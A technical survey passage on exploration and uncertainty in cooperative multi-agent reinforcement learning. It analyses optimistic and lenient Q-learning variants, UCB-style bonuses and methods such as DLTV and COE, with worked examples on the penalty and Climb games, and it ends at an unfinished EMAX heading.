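*Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) studies social dilemmas, in which agents' interests partly conflict, and adds errors in how agents carry out their actions. Treating the partner's policy as a hidden variable improved cooperation only if agents also actively looked for information about it. Looking for information without such a model brought only gradual improvement.

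### What the agents cannot see

Hidden information also makes returns vary. In the decentralised tiger problem, two agents face two doors. A tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, and a treasure is behind the other. At each step, an agent can listen or open a door. With the payoffs in *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs* (2026), the team earns 20 if both agents open the treasure's door and loses 50 if both open the tiger's. It loses 100 if they open different doors, and 101 if one opens the tiger's door while the other listens.

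Suppose both agents open the left door immediately. They earn 20 if the tiger is on the right and lose 50 if it is on the left, for an average of −15. An observer who knew the state would see no randomness in these payoffs, but the agents cannot tell the two states apart, so the same action after the same history can lead to either payoff. More episodes do not remove this spread, and neither does a teammate that always opens the left door. By both tests the spread is aleatoric, at least given what the agents can observe.

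*A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (2017) argues that for a single agent too, situations it cannot tell apart produce what is in effect randomness, even in a deterministic environment. In the video game Pong, for example, the agent could not predict exactly when a reward would come. Unlike the randomness of a coin flip, this kind can shrink if the agent remembers more or looks again. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis, 2011) describes the tiger problem, in which, when both agents listen, each hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85, independently of the other. An agent that has heard the tiger on the right once is 85% sure it is there, and one that has heard it there twice is 97% sure.

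However, neither agent knows what its teammate has learned this way. Suppose both listen once and then open the door opposite the sound. Both hear correctly 72% of the time and earn 20, and both hear wrongly 2% of the time and lose 50. In the remaining 25.5% of cases they hear different things, open different doors and lose 100. The average is −12.2, hardly better than opening the same door at random. If they could tell each other what they heard and open a door only when they agreed, they would average 17.9 each time they opened one. Oliehoek and colleagues describe the difficulty as the lack of a common signal on which the agents can condition their actions. It also adds to teammate uncertainty, since even a teammate with a fixed, sensible policy will act on sounds that the other agent never heard.

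Giving the learner the true state during training does not necessarily help. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero and colleagues, 2024) proves that training can be biased if the critic, the network that estimates values to train the agents' policies, sees only the state. The tiger problem illustrates a likely reason. Listening changes what the agents know but not where the tiger is, so such a critic assigns the same value before and after listening, and cannot credit it for the better decisions that follow. A critic that sees both the state and the agents' histories avoids the bias. In the paper's experiments, the choice of critic made little difference on most tasks, which Lyu and colleagues attribute partly to how little popular benchmarks hide from the agents.

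### "Aleatoric" as a label for everything

Papers often call all of this variation in returns aleatoric. Oh and colleagues use the word for uncertainty that comes from random environments, the presence of several agents and variation in rewards. In *Ensemble-MIX*, Danino and Shimkin (2025) also count teammates' ε-greedy moves and policy changes as aleatoric, but they count an agent's ignorance of those policies as epistemic. *A Survey of Progress on Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Environment* (2023) presents DFAC, a method that combines value decomposition with return distributions, as a response to randomness caused by local observation. The broad use of the term has a precedent in single-agent work. *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that it often covers randomness from the agent's own policy as well as from the environment.

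This does little harm for a single agent, but in a team it hides the difference between the 8 and the 12 in the coin version, as do common ways of measuring uncertainty. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) describes a method that trains an ensemble of networks, each of which estimates the quantiles of the return. The method measures epistemic uncertainty as the variance between the networks' estimates at each quantile level, averaged over levels, and aleatoric uncertainty as the variance across levels of the networks' average estimates.

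Suppose two networks estimate the lower and upper halves of an action's returns, one at −12 and 8, the other at −12 and 0. The variance between their estimates is 0 for the lower half and 16 for the upper, so the epistemic part, the average of the two, is 8. Averaging the networks' estimates gives −12 and 4, whose variance of 64 is the aleatoric part. The two parts add up to 72, the variance of all four numbers. More training would shrink the epistemic part as the networks' estimates converged. But in the original penalty game, with a random teammate, perfectly trained networks that represented every quantile would still give an aleatoric variance of 88.9 for a1. All of that variance comes from the teammate, as in any one-shot game whose payoffs are deterministic and whose state the agents can see. In games with several steps, returns can also vary because state transitions are random.

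Random teammates can also inflate the epistemic part. Danino and Shimkin built a grid world in which one taxi picks up a passenger and hands them over to another. The team earns 10 for a successful handover and delivery, but receives a random penalty drawn from a distribution centred on 0 when two or more taxis are on a busy road in the middle. Each taxi learned with an ensemble of value tables. The tables' disagreement came to concentrate on the road, when it should have been greatest at the handover point and the destination, where the taxis still had something to learn. It also grew as Danino and Shimkin added taxis. Taxis that used this disagreement to guide their exploration earned less during training.

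On the road, chance sets the size of the penalty and teammates determine whether there is one. In a second experiment, on a predator-prey task, Danino and Shimkin changed only the agents' behaviour. When they made all the agents choose their actions more randomly, the variance of the ensemble's estimates rose by 44%. This is what one would expect from the 9.43/√n above. For the same number of tries, noisier returns give a less precise average, so networks trained on different samples disagree more.

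## Learning more from good outcomes than from bad ones

One way to counter relative overgeneralisation is for the agent to learn less from returns below its current estimate, as if its teammate had caused them and would do better later. The agent still uses only its own actions and rewards, so the slot-machine argument applies and no single setting can be right in every game. The methods below differ mainly in how much less they learn from bad outcomes, and for how long.

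### Keeping only the improvements

Distributed Q-learning, which Lauer and Riedmiller introduced in 2000, ignores bad outcomes entirely. In the version that Matignon and colleagues set out, each agent starts all its values at the lowest reward in the game. After each step it computes the usual target from the reward and the next state, and keeps the larger of the old value and the target:

Q(s, a) ← max[ Q(s, a), r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

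In the penalty game all values start at −12. The first time one agent plays a2 and the other plays a3, each agent's value for the action it played rises to 0. When only one agent plays a1, the reward of −12 changes no values. The first time both play a1, both values for a1 rise to 8, and from then on both agents rank a1 first. If they have settled on a2 in the meantime and explore with ε = 0.1, each plays a1 once in 30 rounds, so they need about 900 rounds on average to play it together.

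A second rule deals with ties. Each agent stores its current choice separately and changes it only when another action has a strictly higher value. Suppose two agents succeed only if both go left or both go right. Once they have succeeded on the left, a later success on the right makes the two values equal, but neither agent changes its choice. Without this rule, one might go left and the other right.

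Lauer and Riedmiller's method provably finds an optimal joint policy when rewards and transitions are deterministic, and teammates' exploration cannot spoil what an agent has learned. In the coin version of the penalty game, however, the first lucky flip sets both agents' values for a3 to 12, and the method never lowers them.

### A smaller rate for bad surprises

Hysteretic Q-learning, which Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat proposed in 2007, lets bad outcomes count for something. It computes the ordinary TD error δ and uses two learning rates, with β smaller than α:

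- Q ← Q + αδ if δ is positive,
- Q ← Q + βδ otherwise.

With α = 0.1 and β = 0.01, an agent that values a1 at 0 raises the estimate by 0.8 after a reward of 8 and lowers it by 0.12 after a reward of −12, so one success offsets more than six failures. Amato notes that the method becomes ordinary Q-learning as β approaches α, and distributed Q-learning as β approaches 0 and α approaches 1.

Choosing β is difficult. Matignon and colleagues found that the right value depends on the exploration schedule, because agents need more optimism when their teammates explore more. Lyu and Amato object that a fixed β does not keep optimism synchronized across states and actions. Their method sets the learning rate for each sample according to how likely that sample is under the return distribution learned so far.

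### Forgiving early, averaging later

*Lenience towards Teammates Helps in Cooperative Multiagent Learning* (Panait, Sullivan and Luke, 2013; first published in 2006) reduces the optimism over time. Teammates mostly play badly early in training, so an agent should be lenient about poor results. Later they play sensibly, and a poor result is better evidence about the action itself.

Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, developed this into an algorithm called LMRL2. Each action has a temperature T, which starts at 50 and shrinks by 0.5% every time the agent takes the action. The agent always learns from a reward that is at least as high as its estimate. It learns from a lower one only with probability

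1 − e^(−1/(θT))

where θ sets how long the lenience lasts. With θ = 1 the agent accepts 2% of bad outcomes at first and half of them after about 700 tries of that action. With θ = 10 the halfway point comes after about 1,200 tries, and with θ = 10⁷ after about 3,900. In games with several states, an action also takes on some of the temperature of the state it leads to. Agents visit early states more often than late ones, and without this the early states would cool before news of later rewards had reached them.

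Lenient and distributed learners are both sensitive to their initial value estimates. If an estimate starts too high, the agent treats it as a good result it has already seen and ignores everything below it. In the Climb Game, the success rate Wei and Luke reported fell quickly once the initial value rose above 10, close to the best payoff of 11.

### Where a skewed update settles

All these rules can be compared on one scale. Suppose the teammate's behaviour stays fixed and the learning rates are small. The estimate q stops drifting when the upward and downward corrections cancel on average:

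α × E[amount by which the return exceeds q] = β × E[amount by which it falls short of q]

Returns at or below q contribute zero to the left side of the equation, and returns at or above q contribute zero to the right. The solution q is the expectile of the return distribution at level α/(α + β). Expectiles are related to quantiles, but quantile regression moves the estimate by a fixed amount regardless of the size of the error, whereas these rules move it in proportion to the error. Extreme returns therefore affect an expectile more than a quantile.

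The expectile depends only on the ratio k = β/α. It equals the mean at k = 1 and rises to the highest possible return as k falls to 0. Distributed Q-learning has k = 0. For a lenient learner, k is the probability of updating on a bad outcome. This probability rises as the action's temperature falls, so the learner's target drops from near the highest possible return to the mean.

Against a teammate that plays all three actions equally often, a1 returns 8 a third of the time and −12 otherwise. The condition becomes (8 − q)/3 = k × 2(q + 12)/3, which gives

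- a1: q = (8 − 24k) / (1 + 2k)
- a2: q = −12k / (2 + k)

In the original penalty game, a3 has the same value as a2. Setting the values of a1 and a2 equal gives k = 4/7, and a1 ranks first whenever k is below this limit. Ordinary Q-learning, with k = 1, is well above it, but a moderate skew is enough to rank a1 first. If the top payoff is 4 instead of 8, the limit drops to 1/4.

In the coin version, a3 returns 12 with probability 1/6, 0 with probability 1/3 and −12 with probability 1/2. Its expectile is (12 − 36k)/(1 + 5k) for k up to 1/3 and (4 − 12k)/(1 + k) for larger k.

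| Ratio k | a1 | a2 | a3 with the coin | Ranked first in the coin version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5.33 | −4.00 | −4.00 | a2 and a3 |
| 0.5 | −2.00 | −2.40 | −1.33 | a3 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | −1.57 | 0.48 | a1 |
| 0.2 | 2.29 | −1.09 | 2.40 | a3 |
| 0.1 | 4.67 | −0.57 | 5.60 | a3 |
| 0 | 8.00 | 0.00 | 12.00 | a3 |

a1 beats a3 only if k is between 1/4 and 1/3. Below 1/4 the agent is so optimistic that it prefers the lucky flip, and above 1/3 it is not optimistic enough to overlook its teammate's mismatches. Even inside this window, a1 never leads by more than about 0.02 points. With a learning rate of 0.1, a single reward can move an estimate by a hundred times as much, so in practice the agent would rank the two actions more or less at random.

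If its teammate kept playing at random, a lenient learner with θ = 1 would pass through the window on its own, between roughly its 530th and 600th try of each action. It would then have about 70 tries of each action to act on a difference it can hardly detect.

The window of workable ratios also depends on the teammate's policy. If the teammate ranks a2 first and explores with ε = 0.5, the agent learns to rank a1 first in the original game only if the ratio is below 1/7. With ε = 0.05, the ratio must be below about 0.011. Matignon and colleagues ran into this dependence on exploration when tuning β. In the coin version, if the teammate ranks a2 first and ε = 0.5, no ratio makes the agent rank a1 first. If the teammate already ranks a1 first at that ε, any ratio above about 0.02 keeps a1 first for the agent, so optimism is needed mainly to get the agents to a1 initially.

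### What happens when rewards are random

Wei and Luke compared these methods on the Climb Game and its two stochastic versions. The partially stochastic version is the variant above, in which (B, B) gives a reward of 14 or 0. In the fully stochastic version, every joint action has two possible rewards. For example, (A, A) gives 10 or 12, and (A, B) gives 5 or −65. The average rewards are the same as in the original game, so (A, A) remains the best joint action. They tuned each method separately for each game and counted how many of 10,000 runs ended at (A, A).

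| Method | Original Climb Game | Partially stochastic | Fully stochastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 1,661 | 1,820 | 1,763 |
| Distributed Q-learning | 10,000 | 2,821 | 3,874 |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 10,000 | 7,454 | 2,558 |
| Lenient learning (LMRL2) | 9,999 | 9,930 | 9,016 |

The expectile calculation explains much of this. In the partially stochastic game, with a random teammate, both agents rank A first only at ratios of β to α between about 0.07 and 0.14. Wei and Luke's tuned hysteretic Q-learning used β = 0.01 and α = 0.1, a ratio of 0.1, which is within that range. Distributed Q-learning, with a ratio of 0, favors the action that can yield a reward of 14. In the fully stochastic game, no ratio makes the first agent rank A first, and hysteretic Q-learning did only somewhat better than ordinary Q-learning.

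Matignon and colleagues found the same pattern with other exploration settings and 500 trials per game. In the partially stochastic game, distributed Q-learning reached (A, A) in 7% of trials and hysteretic Q-learning in 82%. In the fully stochastic game, hysteretic Q-learning never reached it.

Lenient learning does better than any fixed ratio, probably because each action has its own temperature. Suppose B's reward of 14 leads both agents to play it most of the time. B then cools, and its value falls from 14 towards 7. Action A, which they have tried less, is still hot and keeps a value near 11. B's value drops below A's once the agents learn from a little over a quarter of B's bad outcomes, so both have reason to switch to A at about the same time.

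Two of Wei and Luke's findings limit what one can conclude from the 9,016 figure. The best θ was 10⁷ in the original game, 1,000 in the partially stochastic one and 10 in the fully stochastic one, so choosing it requires knowing how random the game is. The method also needs a partner that is also lenient. When a lenient learner played the original Climb Game with an ordinary Q-learner, they reached (A, A) in 27 of 10,000 runs.

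Deep versions of lenient learning have to do without a table of temperatures. *Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* maps state-action pairs to temperatures and applies lenience to samples from the replay buffer. In cooperative object-carrying tasks, some with random rewards, its lenient agents were more likely than hysteretic ones to find the optimal policy.

Another way to set the degree of optimism is to measure how often the best reward comes. Recursive FMQ, which Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat proposed in 2008, keeps three numbers for each action: the average reward, the highest reward, and the frequency F with which the highest one has come. It rates the action at

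(1 − F) × average + F × highest

and resets F to 1 whenever a new highest reward appears. In the coin version, two agents that have settled on a3 would see 12 half the time and average 0, so they would rate a3 at 6. Once they hit (a1, a1) together, both would rate a1 at 8, switch to it, and go on getting 8 almost every time. The rule thus handles a case that defeats every fixed ratio against most teammates. In the survey by Matignon and colleagues it found the best joint action in all trials of the partially stochastic Climb Game and in 58% of the fully stochastic ones. It works only for one-shot games, however, and the rating would be less helpful if the coin paid off more often. With a 75% chance of +12 and a 25% chance of −36, the average would still be 0, but the rating would be 9.

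### Throwing out the mismatches

Hysteretic and lenient learners treat every low return alike, whether a mismatch between the agents' actions or bad luck caused it. Palmer and colleagues try to discard only the low returns caused by mismatches. Their algorithm, NUI-DDQN, keeps an interval of acceptable returns, called the negative update interval, for each action. An "action" here may be a whole course of behaviour over an episode, such as picking up a particular tool. The lower end of the interval should match the worst return the agents get when they coordinate.

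The interval starts with both ends at the highest return the agent has seen for that action. The lower end then decays, but only after episodes whose return is close to the highest, so that a long run of mismatches does not widen the interval. The agent stores an episode only if its return is at least as high as the lower end and no more than one standard deviation below the recent average for that action. It then learns from the stored episodes with ordinary, unskewed updates. Each action has its own replay buffer, so that the agent does not forget actions it has stopped taking.

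The experiments used a firefighter version of the Climb Game, in which the choice of which equipment to pick up is irreversible. The reward is 0.8 for two explosive devices, 0.6 for two fire extinguishers, 0.4 for two fire blankets and −1 for an explosive device with an extinguisher. In the partially stochastic version, two extinguishers give 1 60% of the time and 0 otherwise. Each setting had 30 training runs.

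With deterministic rewards, hysteretic agents with a ratio of 0.5 mostly learned to choose the explosives, while those with a ratio of 0.9 shifted to choosing the blankets. The calculation against a random teammate gives a required ratio below about 0.21, so it is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to the exact setting. When rewards were partly random, the agents with a ratio of 0.5 chose the extinguishers more often.

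Lenient agents coped with partly random rewards, but struggled when all rewards were random and the agents could not see each other's choices. They also did poorly in a grid where ten civilians wandered around and blocked paths at random. Palmer and colleagues explain that an agent that stays lenient is misled by lucky rewards, while one that becomes less lenient too early learns from the mismatched actions that still occur. The temperature that controls leniency also falls slowly in a large world, because each state-action pair has its own, and they estimate that this grid has about 16 million pairs.

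NUI-DDQN mostly reached the best joint policy in every setting, though a few runs fell short when all rewards were random and the agents could not see each other when choosing. It also recovered from periods of miscoordination when civilians were present.

This assumes that the agent knows which action an episode belongs to and that the worst coordinated return is better than the penalty for a mismatch. Palmer and colleagues identified the action from the equipment. The coin version breaks the second assumption because a bad flip returns −12, the same as a mismatch. An interval that excludes −12 therefore also excludes the bad flips, and a team playing a3 would value the coin at 12.

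### Skewing the exploration or the value estimate

The methods so far are for agents that learn independently. With value decomposition, a designer can give good outcomes more weight either in the team's value estimate or in a separate estimate used only to guide exploration.

Weighted QMIX, by Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues, takes the first course. It multiplies each sample's squared error by a weight, which is either 1 or a smaller number w. The optimistic variant, OW-QMIX, gives a sample full weight if its target is above the current Q_tot. The central variant, CW-QMIX, gives full weight if the target exceeds the estimated value of the best joint action, or if the sample comes from that joint action. A second network without the monotonic constraint supplies that estimate. Overestimating the value of a mismatch then adds little to the loss, so the monotonic network can give (a1, a1) its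 true value.

Zhang and colleagues take the second course in optimistic ε-greedy exploration. Each agent has its ordinary network, which the team trains with the usual unweighted loss, and an additional optimistic network f. In the idealised form, f for an action changes only when the return r exceeds it:

f ← f + α(r − f) if r > f; otherwise f stays as it is.

The team receives only a total reward, so the training adds up the agents' optimistic values and compares the sum with the TD target. It also replaces the strict rule with a weighted loss, in which errors have weight 1 when the sum is below the target and weight w when it is above. The weight w is greater than zero so that the network can unlearn errors that come from the target. Zhang and colleagues set w to 0.01 in one-shot games and predator-prey, and to 0.5 on SMAC. Since w is the ratio k on the scale above, the method is far less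 optimistic on SMAC.

The agent follows ε-greedy on its ordinary network, but when it explores, it samples from a softmax over f, which favors actions with higher values, instead of sampling uniformly. Except in one-shot games, the method first rescales f to a range from 0 to a bound that grows during training, so exploration starts out uniform and becomes more selective as f improves. If the bound is 2 and one of three actions has the top value while the others share the lowest, the agent picks the top one in 79% of its exploratory moves instead of 33%. In predator-prey, the bound reached 2 after 20,000 steps, when ε was still about 0.9, so the agents used the optimistic network to choose most of their moves for a long time.

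Zhang and colleagues prove that f converges in probability to the highest return for each action. The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- f starts no higher than that highest return.
- Whenever the agent takes the action, its teammates play their matching part with some fixed probability c above 0.
- The team's return splits into one term per agent, and each agent's term is highest for its part of the best joint action.

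The proof shows that each try multiplies the expected gap between f and the maximum by at most (1 − cα). For the penalty game with a random teammate, c is 1/3, and with α = 0.1 the expected gap falls to at most about 3% of its initial size within 100 tries. With ten agents and three actions each, c is 1/19,683, and the bound guarantees that the expected gap halves only after about 136,000 tries. The agents do not keep playing at random, so c should rise as they learn, but the theorem does not cover that.

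A second theorem states that the method samples each agent's best action more often than ε-greedy does. The proof assumes that f already ranks that action first, and it shows only that the method samples the action at least as often as ε-greedy.

With this approach, both QMIX and VDN found the best joint action in the penalty game and in two other versions of it, one with a top payoff of only 4 and one without penalties. OW-QMIX and CW-QMIX also found it in all three. Zhang and colleagues argue that skewing the main loss, as OW-QMIX and CW-QMIX do, restricts learning early in training, and those two methods did learn more slowly in predator-prey than the one Zhang and colleagues propose. None of the three one-shot games has random rewards.

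The theorem's "highest return" is the highest expected return only if rewards are deterministic. In the coin version, it is the return from a lucky flip. If two agents split the total equally and track the maximum exactly, each has an f of 4 for a1, 0 for a2 and 6 for a3. Without rescaling, as in the one-shot experiments, an exploring agent would play a3 about 88% of the time and a1 about 12%. That is well below the 3/8 threshold for a1, so the agents would probably never learn to rank a1 first. In the original game, the same calculation has the agent playing a1 96% of the time.

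The damage is smaller than in weighted QMIX, however, because the ordinary networks still average the coin's two outcomes. They would value (a3, a3) at about 0, and the team would miss the 8 but would not mistake the coin for a better option. If OW-QMIX gave (a3, a3) a value q of its own, q would settle where 12 − q = w(q + 12). With w = 0.01, q is 11.8, so the team would prefer the coin to a certain 8. The value drops below 8 only if w is above 0.2. In longer tasks, both methods take the value of later steps from the unconstrained network, which learns averages, so luck inflates the estimates only through the current reward and the next state.

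## Bonuses for uncertainty: UCB and its multi-agent versions

Skewed updates raise an action's estimated value because some of its returns were high, no matter how often the agent has tried it. Another kind of optimism adds a bonus to each action's estimated value, and the bonus is large for actions that the agent has rarely tried and so knows little about.

### The bandit formula

The simplest setting is a multi-armed bandit, in which a single agent repeatedly chooses among several actions ("arms"), each with a fixed distribution of random rewards. The upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, which *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces to work by Lai and Robbins in 1985, chooses the action with the highest value of

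average reward so far + √(2 log(T²/δ) / N)

Here N is the number of times the agent has tried the action, T is the total number of rounds, and δ is a small probability that the guarantee fails. The square root is the bonus. It comes from a concentration inequality, which limits how far an average of N random rewards is likely to be from the true mean, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. With T = 10,000, δ = 0.1 and rewards that vary by about 1, the bonus is 2.04 after 10 tries, 0.64 after 100 and 0.20 after 1,000.

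Each try of an inferior action lowers its bonus, so this kind of optimism corrects itself. In the example, if an action's mean is 0.5 below the best, the agent will very probably try it no more than about 660 times. After that, twice the bonus is less than 0.5, so even if the action's average is too high by the full bonus, the action cannot rank above the best one.

Lucky rewards therefore do not mislead UCB for long. In the coin version of the penalty game, an agent that keeps playing a3 learns its average reward, and its bonus shrinks. But the same thing happens to a1. Against a random teammate, the score of a1 settles near −5.33 and that of a2 near −4, so an agent that runs UCB alone ends up avoiding a1. UCB's guarantee assumes that each arm has a fixed reward distribution, but these distributions change while the teammate is still learning.

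### DLTV: a bonus from the learned return distribution

Deep reinforcement learning has too many states for simple counting. The spread of a learned return distribution can substitute for counts, and it is available without extra computation. Mavrin, Zhang and colleagues (2019) used this spread to build a bonus for QR-DQN in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration*. They note that the spread of the estimated quantiles mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, and that an exploration bonus has to suppress the aleatoric part.

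They showed why on a bandit with ten arms, whose means they drew from a standard normal distribution. The best arm had a standard deviation of 1 and the others 5. An agent that chose the arm with the highest mean + c × standard deviation failed because the noisy arms' bonuses stayed large. On average, the best of ten such means exceeds the second best by only 0.54, so any c above about 0.13 is enough to favour a noisier arm.

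Their method, decaying left truncated variance (DLTV), makes two changes. It multiplies the bonus by a factor that falls during training,

c_t = c √(log t / t)

where t is the time step. This is the rate at which, by the theory of quantile regression, the estimation error shrinks. DLTV also measures only the upper side of the distribution, since the chance of an unusually bad return is no reason to explore. With N quantile estimates θ₁ to θ_N, it uses

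σ₊² = (1/2N) × Σ from i = N/2 to N of (θ_{N/2} − θᵢ)²

which compares each quantile above the median with the median. The agent picks the action with the highest Q + c_t σ₊ and does without ε-greedy exploration. On a bandit where the best arm's rewards had a long lower tail and the others' a long upper tail, the upper-side bonus clearly beat one based on the whole variance.

On 49 Atari games, with c = 50 and three runs per game, DLTV's cumulative reward was on average 483% higher than QR-DQN's. A very large gain on Venture contributed to that average, but DLTV also beat QR-DQN on 12 of 14 games that are hard to explore. On Venture, a constant coefficient did much worse than the decaying one. In the driving simulator CARLA, DLTV reached near-optimal safety rewards in half the time QR-DQN needed.

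However, the decay does not separate the two kinds of uncertainty, because it depends on the total number of steps, while N in the UCB formula counts tries of one action. Late in training, an action the agent has hardly tried gets the same small multiplier as one it has tried thousands of times. The survey *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that DLTV never estimates epistemic uncertainty explicitly and relies on the schedule to remove the aleatoric part. *Variance Control for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports more efficient exploration with a more accurate variance estimate than DLTV's, but that estimate still includes the spread caused by chance.

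### The bonus on the two games

In a team, the spread of an agent's returns also depends on how much its teammates' actions vary. Against a teammate that plays all three actions equally often, the standard deviation of the returns is 9.43 for a1 and 5.66 for a2. For a3, it is 5.66 in the original game and 8.94 in the coin version. The table gives mean + c × standard deviation.

| c | a1 | a2 | a3 with the coin | Ranked first, original game | Ranked first, coin version |
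|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5.33 | −4.00 | −4.00 | a2 and a3 | a2 and a3 |
| 0.2 | −3.45 | −2.87 | −2.21 | a2 and a3 | a3 |
| 0.5 | −0.62 | −1.17 | 0.47 | a1 | a3 |
| 1 | 4.09 | 1.66 | 4.94 | a1 | a3 |
| 2 | 13.52 | 7.31 | 13.89 | a1 | a3 |
| 3 | 22.95 | 12.97 | 22.83 | a1 | a1 |

In the original game, a1 ranks first when c exceeds 1.33/3.77, or about 0.35. The bonus that Mavrin and colleagues warned about is useful here, because the teammate's changing actions give a1 the largest spread. In the coin version, a3, the action that depends on luck, ranks first for every c between 0 and about 2.76, so a bonus that starts above 2.76 and decays to 0 passes through that whole range. With the schedule from the Atari experiments, c_t falls below 2.76 after about 2,600 steps. In the original game, the same schedule would favour a1 for about 250,000 steps.

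With the upper-side measure, the numbers change but a3 is still ahead when c is small. In the original game, σ₊ is 8.16 for a1 and 0 for a2, so a1 comes first once c exceeds 0.16. In the coin version, half of a3's returns are −12 and the rest are 0 or more, so any number from −12 to 0 is a valid median. If the network estimates the median as 0, a1 comes first only when c exceeds 0.28. If the estimate is −6, c must exceed 0.55, and if it is very close to −12, a3 beats a1 at every c.

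These figures assume a random teammate, but the teammate is also reacting to its own bonus. If both agents settle on a3 before they have learned to play a1 together, a3 averages 0 with a standard deviation of 12. Its score of 12c is then above a1's −5.33 + 9.43c for every c, so neither increasing nor decaying the bonus makes them switch to a1. If they have already played a1 together long enough to expect a reward of 8 every time, decaying the bonus does help, because a1's spread is then 0 and its score of 8 beats a3's 12c once c falls below 0.67.

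### Why separate bonuses can miss the best joint action

Basing the bonus on counts instead of the spread of returns stops it from favoring actions just because their returns are noisy, but agents can still miss joint actions. Suppose two agents with three actions each cycle through the joint actions (a1, a2), (a2, a3) and (a3, a1) 100 times. Each agent has then tried each of its actions 100 times, so its bonuses are small and equal. But the team has tried only three of the nine joint actions, and never (a1, a1). An agent's counts of its own actions don't show this because they sum over the teammate's actions.

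Zhao, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Conditionally Optimistic Exploration for Cooperative Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on a game with eight agents and three actions each. One of the 6,561 joint actions pays 1 with probability 0.9. The others pay 1 with probability 0, 0.4 or 0.8, depending on the version of the game. Agents that each kept their own reward averages and count bonuses were slow to find the best joint action, and their results varied widely across 50 runs. Agents whose bonuses depended on each other's actions found it quickly in every version, even when each agent averaged its rewards separately. These results are also evidence that count bonuses can work when rewards are random.

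### Conditionally optimistic exploration

The method that Zhao and colleagues propose, conditionally optimistic exploration (COE), makes the agents choose one after another during training. The order is arbitrary but fixed, and all agents still act at the same moment. Each agent i knows what the agents before it have chosen, written a_<i, and picks the action with the highest value of

Qᵢ(τᵢ, aᵢ) + c_act √(2 log N(s, a_<i) / N(s, a_<i, aᵢ))

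where τᵢ is the agent's history and N(·) counts how often the team has been in state s and made those choices. The formula comes from UCT, a tree-search algorithm that applies UCB at every branching point. Here the state is the root of the tree, and each agent's choice is one level of branches.

Conditioning the counts on agent 1's action can make agent 2 explore a1 at a much smaller c_act. Suppose that in 100 rounds of the penalty game, each agent has played a1 20 times and the other two actions 40 times each. When agent 1 played a1, agent 2 played a1 twice and a2 and a3 nine times each. If agent 1 now chooses a1 and c_act = 1, agent 2's bonus is √(2 log 20 / 2) = 1.73 for a1 and 0.82 for the others. If agent 2 counted only its own actions, the bonuses would be 0.68 and 0.48, whatever agent 1 chose. Since a1 averages 1.33 less than a2 against a random teammate, agent 2 would respond with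 a1 if c_act were above about 1.5 with the conditional counts, or about 6.7 with counts of its own actions only.

COE adds two further bonuses during training. One adds c_rew/√N(s, a) to the team's reward, where a is the joint action, and the other adds a similar term with weight c_boot to each agent's value for the next step. These make the learned values optimistic, so the optimism does not disappear before the network has had time to learn. For large state spaces, COE uses a random projection to turn each state into a string of 8 to 16 plus and minus signs, and counts visits to strings instead of states. At deployment the agents drop all bonuses and act on their own Qᵢ.

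COE makes the team sample the best joint action, but the value network still has to learn from the samples. If the bonuses lead the team to visit all nine joint actions about equally often, the data resemble those Zhang and colleagues used when they found that QMIX assigns (a1, a1) a value of −7.76. The eight-agent game has no penalty for a partial match, so it does not test whether COE avoids this problem.

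Zhao and colleagues compared COE with three methods on nine tasks. They built every method on QMIX and trained it for four million steps, with five runs each. The three methods were QMIX with ε-greedy exploration, MAVEN (described below), and EMC, which rewards agents for errors in predicting their individual values. Two variants of COE show what the conditioning contributes. One gives each agent bonuses based on its own counts, and the other has only the bonus on the team's reward. The table gives the average return over all of training, or the average share of battles won for the two SMAC tasks.

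| Task | COE | Own counts | Reward bonus only | EMC | MAVEN | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse Tag | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Sparse Spread | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Foraging, 10×10, 3 agents, 3 items | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| Foraging, 15×15, 3 agents, 5 items | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Foraging, 15×15, 4 agents, 3 items | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
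| Foraging, 15×15, 4 agents, 5 items | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Adversary | 17.77 | 17.70 | 17.15 | 16.73 | 19.57 | 18.20 |
| SMAC 2s-vs-1sc | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| SMAC 3s-vs-5z | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.13 |

In the foraging tasks, agents and food items have levels, and a group can pick up an item only if its members' levels add up to at least the item's level. COE does best in all six sparse-reward tasks (the first six rows), and its advantage over separate counts is largest with four agents and three items.

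The SMAC results are weak evidence about conditioning. Zhao and colleagues tuned the three bonus weights on one task per benchmark. The best c_boot was 0 on all three benchmarks, and on SMAC the best c_act was also 0, so the agents' choices there did not depend on the conditional bonus. With that setting COE is almost the same algorithm as the variant with only a reward bonus, yet COE won 45% of battles on 3s-vs-5z and the variant won 25%. The difference must come from the random seeds or from details such as how coarsely the method groups states. The best evidence for the conditional bonus comes from the foraging tasks, where it was the only bonus switched on.

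*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Reward* (2026) also computes optimistic values agent by agent in a fixed order. Each agent estimates how much its action adds to the team's reward, given the policies of the agents before it. This suits tasks with diminishing returns, in which each additional agent adds less than the one before. The penalty game is the opposite, because a1 is worth more when the teammate also plays it.

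### EMAX: disagreement between value networks

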